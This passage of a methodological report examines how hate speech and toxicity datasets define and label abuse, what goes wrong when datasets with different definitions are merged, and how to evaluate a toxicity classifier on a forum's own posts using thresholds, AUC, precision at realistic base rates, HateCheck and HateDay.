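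| Continuous score | Measuring Hate Speech | Ten answers, such as "inferior" for the status of women and "strongly disagree" for a call to violence |

A single broad label takes the least annotation work, because annotators answer one question and harmful posts turn up fairly often. If 4% of random tweets are abusive or hateful, as in the Founta sample, annotators must read about 25,000 to find 1,000. At 2%, the most that *HateDay* found for hate speech alone, they must read 50,000. That extra work pushes the makers of narrow datasets towards focused sampling, which hurts transfer. However, with only a broad label, nobody can later pick the sexist posts out of the toxic ones.

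A single narrow label gives an operator exactly the category it asked for, but the benign class then mixes harmless posts with other kinds of abuse. If the only label were racism, the reply to the reporter would be labelled benign.

If each post can have several labels, the reply can be labelled as both an insult and identity hate, which the single-label Founta and Davidson datasets do not allow. But rare labels then depend on a few annotators noticing them. TensorFlow describes each of the six Wikipedia labels as a yes or no, based on whether most annotators assigned it. If only four in ten annotators recognise the stereotype about women, the reply is recorded as an insult but not as identity hate.

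### A score built from ten questions

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus treats hate as a matter of degree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) places comments on a scale from supportive speech, through neutral speech, to hostility, dehumanisation, calls for violence and calls for genocide. Annotators name the groups a comment concerns and then answer ten questions, such as whether the comment is respectful towards those groups, whether it humiliates them and whether it calls for violence against them. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording of the questions.

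A Rasch model, a type of statistical model also used to score exams, combines the answers. It assumes that

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability that an annotator gives answer *k* and *p*ₖ₋₁ the probability of the next milder answer. The comment's hate score is *θ*. The question's difficulty is *δ*, which is high for genocide because few comments go that far. The annotator's threshold for seeing hate is *α*, and *τ*ₖ reflects how rarely people choose answer *k* over the one below it.

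If *θ* − *δ* − *τ*ₖ is 0.5 for "agree" on the question about insults, an annotator with *α* = 0 is 1.65 times as likely to choose "agree" as "neither agree nor disagree". For an annotator with *α* = 1, the ratio is 0.61. This annotator will usually give the milder answer, and the model accounts for this through *α* instead of lowering the comment's score.

Users can also choose their own cut-off. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* suggests treating scores above 0.5 as roughly hate speech and scores from −1 to 0.5 as neutral or ambiguous. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that the scores are reliable enough to separate five or six levels. A yes-or-no label would reduce these to two.

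Labelling in this much detail is expensive. Annotators took a median of 49 minutes to label 26 comments and earned $7. With 11,143 annotators, that comes to about $78,000, or nearly $2 for each of the 39,565 comments left after quality checks. Although the scheme has ten questions, most are about the groups that the annotator has named, so it captures little about swearing or insults unrelated to a group.

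### Broad labels first, narrower ones beneath

The main argument for a hierarchy is that specific labels can be merged into broader ones later. Replacing words in a file is enough to turn "sexist" into "hateful" and "hateful" into "harmful", but turning "harmful" back into "sexist" takes new annotation. A hierarchy also saves work. In OLID, annotators had to judge whether an offence had a target for only 4,640 of the 14,100 tweets, and what kind of target for only 4,089.

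Other datasets use two layers of labels. *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) separates abuse from hate and then sorts hate into racism, sexism, homophobia, religion and others. For example, its guidelines label "She is a bitch" as abusive and "all women are bitches" as hateful. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) first asks whether a text is hateful, then records the type and target of the hate. Because its top label covers only hate, offensive posts that are not hateful end up in the benign class.

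The lower levels of a hierarchical scheme quickly run short of examples. OLID has only 395 training tweets whose target is neither an individual nor a group, and none of the three models that Zampieri and colleagues tried had an F1 above 0.05 on that category. In the Tunisian dataset, very few comments are labelled as homophobic or religious hate.

Swamy and colleagues asked whether OLID's hierarchy could replace the separate schemes for hate speech, racism and sexism. They concluded that it shows how much those categories overlap but could hardly replace them, because it is still useful to know whether a post is racist or sexist. Their OLID-trained classifier put about a quarter of hate speech in the group category, compared with 20% of the Davidson dataset's offensive tweets and 10% of the Founta dataset's abusive ones. The group category is therefore somewhat informative about hate speech,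 but not enough to identify it.

Part of the problem is that OLID's definition of a group includes people who share a political affiliation. In one sample tweet that Zampieri and colleagues label as an attack on a group, the writer asks what is wrong with "these idiots". Half of OLID's tweets come from searches for political keywords, so many of its group insults are probably about parties and their supporters. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), which used the scheme for several languages, leaves political affiliation out of its definition but keeps "other common characteristic", which could still cover it.

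Swamy and colleagues propose a different second level that would sort offensive posts into hate speech, bullying or trolling, and offensive language that abuses nobody, and a third that would divide hate speech into racism, sexism and other kinds. This scheme would keep the categories that OLID's levels lose and give a narrow classifier a benign class whose contents are known.

A hierarchy of either kind still assumes that all hate speech is offensive. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) reject that assumption in *Subjective Isms?*, arguing that offence is a reader's personal reaction, while hate depends on whether a statement draws on a stereotype that a society shares. Their examples include the claim that women need to be protected, which many readers would find inoffensive. Under OLID's rules, annotators could label such a post "not offensive" and would then not consider its target.

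They recommend labelling hate and offence separately, and asking annotators whether a post refers to a stereotype about a group. The safest version of "broad first" is therefore to ask both questions about every post. On a dataset like OLID, annotators would then answer the second question for 14,100 posts instead of 4,640, roughly three times as many. The extra answers would show how often hate speech falls outside the broad label, which a hierarchy cannot show.

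### Why a broad label is not enough

Laws and platform rules treat hate speech as different in kind from rudeness. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to its member states, defines hate speech as expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people because of characteristics such as religion, nationality or sex, or that denigrates them for that reason. It calls on governments to distinguish criminal hate speech from hate speech covered by civil or administrative law. For offensive expression that is not severe enough to restrict, it recommends other responses, such as counter-speech and education. A classifier trained only on an "offensive" label puts all three in one class.

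Text labels cannot settle the legal question either. Under the recommendation, authorities should weigh the speaker's intent and role, the political context and the size of the audience. An annotator cannot reliably judge any of these from a single post, so a narrow label can at most flag posts for a lawyer or moderator to examine.

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads bans direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics, including race, religious affiliation, disability, sexual orientation, sex and gender identity. The more severe of its two tiers includes dehumanising comparisons and slurs, and the other includes insults and calls for exclusion. The reply to the reporter probably belongs in the less severe tier because it insults women's intelligence. If the writer had said only that this reporter doesn't understand football, Meta's *Bullying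 and harassment* policy would apply instead.

A narrow label needs checking against the policy it will be used to enforce. Meta's policy protects immigrants only from the more severe attacks, so a classifier trained on HatEval could flag insults to immigrants that the policy allows.

A broad score can also hide poor performance on hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues found that their hate scores had a correlation of 0.66 with Jigsaw's toxicity scores and 0.84 with the scores of a RoBERTa model trained on their own labels, though RoBERTa had the advantage of learning from the same annotators. Jigsaw's narrower score for identity attacks had a correlation of only 0.42, so a narrowly named score isn't necessarily better at measuring hate speech. The Wikipedia-trained classifier's poor recall on sexist tweets is a clearer example, and it was detectable only because the test tweets had narrow labels.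 An operator that trains on a broad label still needs test data labelled by type and target of abuse.

### One definition or many opinions

Designers of a labelling scheme must also decide how much to rely on annotators' own judgement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one written definition, from descriptive annotation, in which each person gives their own opinion and the dataset keeps the disagreement.

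"Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" reports an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition. Average agreement was 74% for personal opinions, 94% for detailed guidelines and 73% for the short definition. A short definition therefore left annotators about as divided as no definition, which helps explain why classifiers can transfer badly between datasets with similar definitions. The experiment was small, and it measured agreement within one team. Another team with different guidelines could agree just as strongly on different labels.

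Prescriptive data suits an operator that has to enforce a rule. Later users can read the guidelines to decide whether the rule matches theirs, but if it doesn't, a single yes-or-no label is of little help. With descriptive data from 20 annotators, later users can count a post as harmful when 5, 10 or 15 annotators object, or study how groups of annotators differ. However, it is hard to use this data to train a classifier to follow a rule chosen in advance, and hard to tell a minority opinion from a mistake.

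Descriptive annotation also needs many annotators per post to reveal much about a population's views. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 annotators, but for only 15 posts. They consider most existing datasets an unsatisfactory compromise that neither surveys opinion nor applies one rule consistently. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation to content moderation and also recommends the prescriptive approach.

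Cercas Curry and colleagues object that descriptive annotation treats every view of racism or sexism as equally valid. They cite a study in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at recognising anti-Black racism. They suggest recruiting annotators with relevant experience and letting others say that they lack it. They concede that guidelines cannot cover every case and that members of a targeted group can fail to recognise an attack on it.

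Measuring Hate Speech partly solves this problem, because its public release includes each annotator's answers as well as the adjusted score. But its adjustment gives each annotator one threshold for all comments. Sachdeva and colleagues report that annotators were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belong to, which a single threshold cannot capture.

For moderation, a detailed written definition is the better choice, with each annotator's label kept alongside the final one. Publishing the individual labels takes no extra work, and later users can see from them which posts the definition left unclear.

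### Merging datasets whose definitions differ

Merging datasets goes wrong most easily in the benign class. *Define Your Terms* (2024) collects the definitions from several datasets. In one, "not offensive" means that a post contains no offence or profanity. In another, "not hate speech" explicitly includes offensive language, defamation and hate against other targets. If a merged dataset labels both classes "benign", the classifier is trained on contradictory examples.

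The problem can be large. If the Davidson dataset, with only hate speech counted as harmful, were merged with all of OLID, the result would contain 19,190 offensive tweets labelled benign, from the Davidson dataset, and 4,640 labelled harmful, from OLID. About four in five offensive tweets would be labelled benign.

Merging labels can also count non-toxic posts as toxic. In *Data Integration for Toxic Comment Classification*, Risch, Schmidt and Krestel describe their software, which downloads more than 40 datasets and converts their 162 labels to a common format. To reduce the labels to two classes, they count five ("none", "normal", "other", "positive" and "appropriate") as non-toxic, discard posts that annotators skipped, and count all other labels as toxic. Taken literally, this rule makes the Founta dataset's spam toxic, along with another dataset's counter-narratives, which are replies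 written to rebut hate speech. Swamy and colleagues counted the same kind of spam, 14,030 tweets in their version, as benign. Users can edit the software's mapping, and they should do so before training on the result.

In *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined nine English and German datasets and found no common definition of abusive language. In their experiments on three of the German datasets, even minor differences between them made classifiers generalise worse.

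A few rules would prevent most of these errors:

- Match labels by their definitions and by a sample of posts, since labels with the same name can cover different content.
- Count a post as benign only if its annotators considered the kind of harm that the merged label covers. HatEval's benign tweets fail this test for any label wider than hate against women or immigrants.
- Leave uncertain posts out, or train a model with a separate output for each label and skip the outputs for which a post has no answer.
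- Keep the original label beside the merged one, and report how many posts of each original class went into each new class.

Applying these rules depends on what a dataset's creators published. Swamy and colleagues ask creators to state which part of abusive language their dataset represents. With the full labelling guidelines, the search terms and a description of the abuse left in the benign class, later users could answer most of their questions.

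Dataset makers could go further and record the reason for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators note which guideline applies to each post, because the published labels otherwise lose that link. Had Waseem and Hovy recorded which of their 11 criteria each tweet met, a researcher merging their data with the Davidson dataset could remove the tweets that qualified only because of a slur. Recorded reasons would also help when a rule changes. An earlier version of Meta's policy, still visible in its change log, banned the statement that males are superior to females and expressions of dismissal such as "I don't like" a group. The current text lists neither. A moderation team that had recorded which clause each post broke could update its labels by changing the list of banned clauses, without rereading the posts.

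## Evaluating a classifier on an unseen corpus

Suppose a sports forum wants to find hate speech and has a classifier trained on the Wikipedia toxicity dataset. The classifier's published scores measure how well it detects toxicity, not hate speech, in other people's posts. The forum can find out how well the classifier will work on its own posts by labelling some of them for hate speech and following the six steps below.

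### 1. Write down both definitions and the mapping between them

Before testing, the forum should write the definition behind the source label next to the rule it wants to enforce, and decide how each kind of post counts under both. This separates errors caused by differences between the definition and the rule from errors the classifier makes by itself.

| Kind of post | Toxic (source)? | Hate speech (target)? | Error to expect from a perfect toxicity classifier |
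|---|---|---|---|
| Slur aimed at a group | Yes | Yes | None |
| Insult unrelated to identity | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Calmly worded stereotype | Not always | Yes | Some misses |
| Friendly swearing | No | No | None |

The mapping from a dataset's labels to two classes belongs in the same document, because results under different mappings are not comparable. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) publish their full mapping in *Self-Train, Then Buy*. They count a Davidson tweet as hate if most annotators chose hate speech, or if most chose offensive and at least one chose hate speech. They drop the remaining offensive tweets. Under this mapping, 52.6% of their Davidson test set is hate. *HateCheck* counts all offensive tweets as non-hateful, which leaves 5.8% of the same dataset as hate.

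### 2. Test on held-out posts from the source

A classifier that does badly on held-out posts from its own dataset has not learned its label, so a low score on another dataset is weak evidence about transfer. The held-out posts should come from authors who do not appear in the training data, because a few prolific authors can inflate the score.

The source score also gives a reference point for measuring the drop. Yin and Zubiaga put the drops in Swamy and colleagues' grid at 2 to 30 points of macro-F1. If the target has enough labels, training a second classifier on it shows how much of the drop comes from the target being hard to classify.

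### 3. Test on several targets

Results on a single target corpus can be misleading for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In HatEval, for example, annotators labeled tweets with certain hashtags and terms as hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets. Shubeli and colleagues therefore took their main HatEval test posts from the training set.

A sensible set of test data for the forum would be one dataset with a broad label, one or two with narrow labels, and a random sample of the forum's own posts. The forum should report each result separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one dataset and changes whenever someone adds another.

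### 4. Report each kind of harm and each kind of benign post

The evaluation should report recall for each kind of harm and each target group, and the false positive rate for each kind of benign post. On the forum, benign posts would include ordinary talk about sport, friendly or frustrated swearing, reclaimed slurs, neutral mentions of minorities, and posts that quote hate speech to object to it. The evaluation should also report results separately for rude posts that attack nobody's identity, because they are benign under the forum's rule but harmful under the source label.

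Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's Wikipedia-trained classifier wrongly flagged few normal tweets overall, but about three-quarters of those in the profane topic. That group had only about 50 tweets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.86. Each row of results should therefore include the number of posts it is based on.

### 5. Check whether the decision threshold still fits

Most classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. These scores can shift on new data. Suppose harmful posts score about 0.9 and benign ones about 0.1 on the source corpus, but 0.4 and 0.05 on the target corpus. The classifier still ranks every harmful post above every benign one, but it flags no harmful posts at a threshold of 0.5.

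*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models on datasets left out of training. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that the best threshold varies widely between hate speech detectors. Some detectors perform about equally well across a broad range of thresholds, while others perform much worse if the threshold is slightly off.

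The forum can label a few hundred of its posts, use them to pick a threshold, and keep them out of the final test. Picking the threshold on the test posts gives a best-case score that no one could achieve in use. If the forum has no labels to spare, it should choose the threshold on held-out source data and accept some loss in performance.

#### Measures that need no threshold

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of harmful posts does not affect AUC, as long as the mix of posts within each class stays the same.

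Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on one of three datasets (Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain) and tested it on another, the target, for all six combinations. The average AUC was 0.672, so the classifier ranked a hateful post above a benign one about two times in three. Llama-3 with eight billion parameters, prompted to classify the posts directly, averaged 0.874. BERT reached 0.861 after further training on target posts that Llama-3 had labelled with high confidence, without any human labels from the target.

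Either AUC or F1 can indicate good transfer when the other does not. If a classifier's scores shift on the new corpus but their ranking holds, AUC stays high while F1 at the old threshold drops sharply. The classifier has transferred and needs only a new threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports such a case for a detector of AI-written text, whose AUC on new data was 0.995 although its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 had suggested a much weaker model.

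F1 can also make transfer look better than it is, because it can rise when a classifier flags more posts. Flagging every HatEval tweet gives a harmful-class F1 of 0.59 but an AUC of 0.5, since every tweet gets the same score. In a medical example from *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), the target population had more positive cases than the source, and one model seemed to beat a baseline by 0.089 in F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The gain vanished when the baseline's threshold was chosen on source data, and AUC showed no gain.

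A high AUC doesn't mean a classifier is ready for use. Much of the area comes from thresholds that no moderator would choose because the classifier would flag a large share of benign posts. AUC also doesn't account for how rare harmful posts are, which affects what share of the flagged posts is harmful.

### 6. Estimate precision at the share of harmful posts expected in use

With *p* for the share of harmful posts, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

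precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The Wikipedia-trained classifier had a recall of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.04 on abusive and normal tweets. At those rates, if 30% of posts are harmful, the classifier catches 282 of the 300 harmful posts in every 1,000. It also flags 28 of the 700 benign posts, so its precision is 282/310, or 0.91. If only 1% are harmful, it catches 9.4 of the 10 harmful posts and wrongly flags 39.6 of the 990 benign ones, so its precision is 0.19 and about four out of five flagged posts are harmless.

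The table compares this calculation with published estimates of how common abuse is. For news comments, the estimates come from *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024), which estimated the toxic share of comments on news topics during 2022.

| Setting | Share of harmful posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical research dataset | 30% | 0.91 |
| News comments on YouTube | 12.9% | 0.78 |
| News comments on Reddit | 7.8% | 0.66 |
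| Random tweets, upper estimate | 3% | 0.42 |
| Illustration | 1% | 0.19 |
| Random tweets, lower estimate | 0.1% | 0.02 |

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cite Founta and colleagues for the random-tweet estimates, and also cite a range of 0.001% to 8% across platforms. The forum probably doesn't know where it falls in that range, so it should calculate precision for several values.

When few posts are harmful, small changes in the false positive rate have a large effect on precision. Removing normal comments about Wikipedia editing from the training data raised this classifier's macro-F1 by only 0.02, but it would raise precision from 0.19 to 0.24 if 1% of posts were harmful. For half of the flagged posts to be harmful at that share, with recall still at 0.94, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1%.

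The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in use. According to Wu and Resnick, this is reasonable if harmful posts look alike wherever they appear, and benign posts do too, so that only the proportions change. The assumption fails if the benign posts change, for instance when a classifier trained on benign discussions of Wikipedia editing is applied to discussions of boxing. Running the classifier on a random sample of the forum's posts tests this directly, since few of them will be harmful.

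Measuring recall in use is harder. If 1% of posts are harmful, 1,000 unflagged posts would contain on average fewer than one missed harmful post. Wu and Resnick recommend using the classifier's scores to choose which posts to label, oversampling the rare score ranges and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

The share of flagged posts is also a poor estimate of how much abuse a site has. At a true share of 1%, this classifier flags 4.9% of posts. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by *r* − *f* recovers the true share: (0.049 − 0.04) / 0.90 = 0.01. But this correction depends on an accurate false positive rate. If the rate on the forum were really 0.045, the same 4.9% would mean only about 0.45% of posts were harmful.

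### HateCheck

HateCheck is a test that does not inherit any dataset's sampling or labelling. Its makers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short English cases for 29 functional tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases, such as threats, slurs and misspelt insults, and the other 11 contain harmless cases that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Most cases come from templates filled in with each of seven groups.

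The table shows the percentage of cases that each of four systems classified correctly in tests from 2020 and early 2021. Two were BERT models trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, with only hate speech counted as harmful. The other two were commercial systems, Perspective API's identity attack score and the moderation tool SiftNinja.

| Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
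|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Implicit derogation (hateful) | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
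| Abuse of individuals, not hate | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |

The two BERT models scored about 0.70 in macro-F1 on held-out posts from the datasets they were trained on. On HateCheck, where 68.8% of the cases are hateful, both were less accurate than a rule that flags everything. They labeled most denials and denunciations of hate as hateful.

Recent models do far better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for the four older systems. Some models still have trouble with posts that quote hate in order to challenge it. MiniMax got 27 of those 173 cases wrong (about 16%), while Llama-3 got 94% of them wrong in *A Modular Taxonomy for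 Hate Speech Definitions*.

High overall scores also hide differences between target groups. Wang and Song compared cases that were identical except for the group. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often classed a statement about women as personal dislike but the same words about trans people as an attack on a group.

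Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly narrow either gap. It widened Hy4's gap on immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition names national origin but not immigration status. The forum would need to check its own rule for such omissions at step 1.

All four models failed on the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets that the models labeled hateful. The models apply that label more broadly than HateCheck does. A toxicity classifier is designed to flag such abuse and would make the same errors, so its users should leave out the tests of abuse outside protected groups or report them separately.

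Passing HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks the specific weaknesses the test covers. The test cases average about nine words and exclude anything on which people might reasonably disagree, such as humour. They have also been public for years, and *Modular Taxonomy* suggests that Llama-3 may have seen them in training. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides similar tests in ten other languages.

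### HateDay

HateDay comes much closer to the conditions of use because Tonneau and colleagues drew its tweets at random. On average, 0.7% of them are hateful, from 0.2% in the Kenyan sample to 1.7% in the Indian one. The researchers tested publicly available detectors on HateDay, earlier academic datasets and HateCheck, and measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Across the models, languages and countries, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

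The English results, in percent, follow the same pattern.

| Detector | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (identity attack) | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Best open classifier | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |

Part of this fall comes from the lower share of hateful posts in HateDay. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of positives, which is about 69% on HateCheck and 0.4% on HateDay's English tweets. Perspective API's average precision is therefore about 1.4 times chance on HateCheck (95.1%) and 25 times chance on HateDay (10.1%). The fall does not mean that the detectors lost nine-tenths of their ability to recognise hate, but the HateDay scores reflect what a moderator would face, since hate is that rare in practice.

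Rarity is only part of the explanation. Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better in languages and countries where the groups covered by academic datasets matched the groups people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76). Performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. Political hate, which they count as hate speech, was common on Twitter but scarce in the datasets, and the detectors missed it disproportionately often.

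They conclude that public detectors are too error-prone to remove posts automatically. Human reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate speech, which for English means 5.1 million tweets a day. Reading 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages.

The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher. The individual scores are also uncertain because the samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 in the Kenyan sample to 430 in the Indian one. Even so, when 0.7% of posts are hateful, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 would need a false positive rate of about 0.6% for half of its flags to be correct.

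### What a good toxicity score supports

The Wikipedia-trained classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.90 on tweets. This supports the claim that a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia can find openly abusive English tweets with few false alarms on ordinary ones. The score can also be compared with those of other classifiers tested on the same tweets.

That result does not support the claim that the classifier detects hate speech. Supporting it requires measuring recall on hateful posts, ideally for each target group. On the same test, recall was 0.62 for hateful tweets and lower for sexist and racist ones. Success on known kinds of abuse also does not carry over to new ones. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) tested general abuse classifiers on anti-Asian hate speech from the Covid-19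 pandemic. The classifiers were fairly reliable on explicit abuse but failed on new, subtler forms.

A toxicity classifier also flags abuse that isn't hate speech, so good recall on every kind of hate speech would show only that it catches hate speech. Suppose the classifier has the rates above, 0.7% of posts are hateful, and offensive posts are 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, as in HateDay. If it flags offensive posts as often as it flagged abusive tweets, only 3% to 7% of its flags would be hate speech. Counting every flag as hate speech would greatly overstate how much hate speech is on a site.

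The forum could still use the classifier as a first filter and have people or a language model pick out the hate speech from what it flags. With a recall of 0.62 on hate, the filter would discard 38% of the hateful posts before they were reviewed, so the whole system could catch at most 62%. The forum could lower the threshold to keep more of them, but it would then have more posts to review.

HateCheck and HateDay used Perspective API's identity attack score, which is narrower than the toxicity score the API is known for. Their results therefore do not show how well the toxicity score would have detected hate speech.
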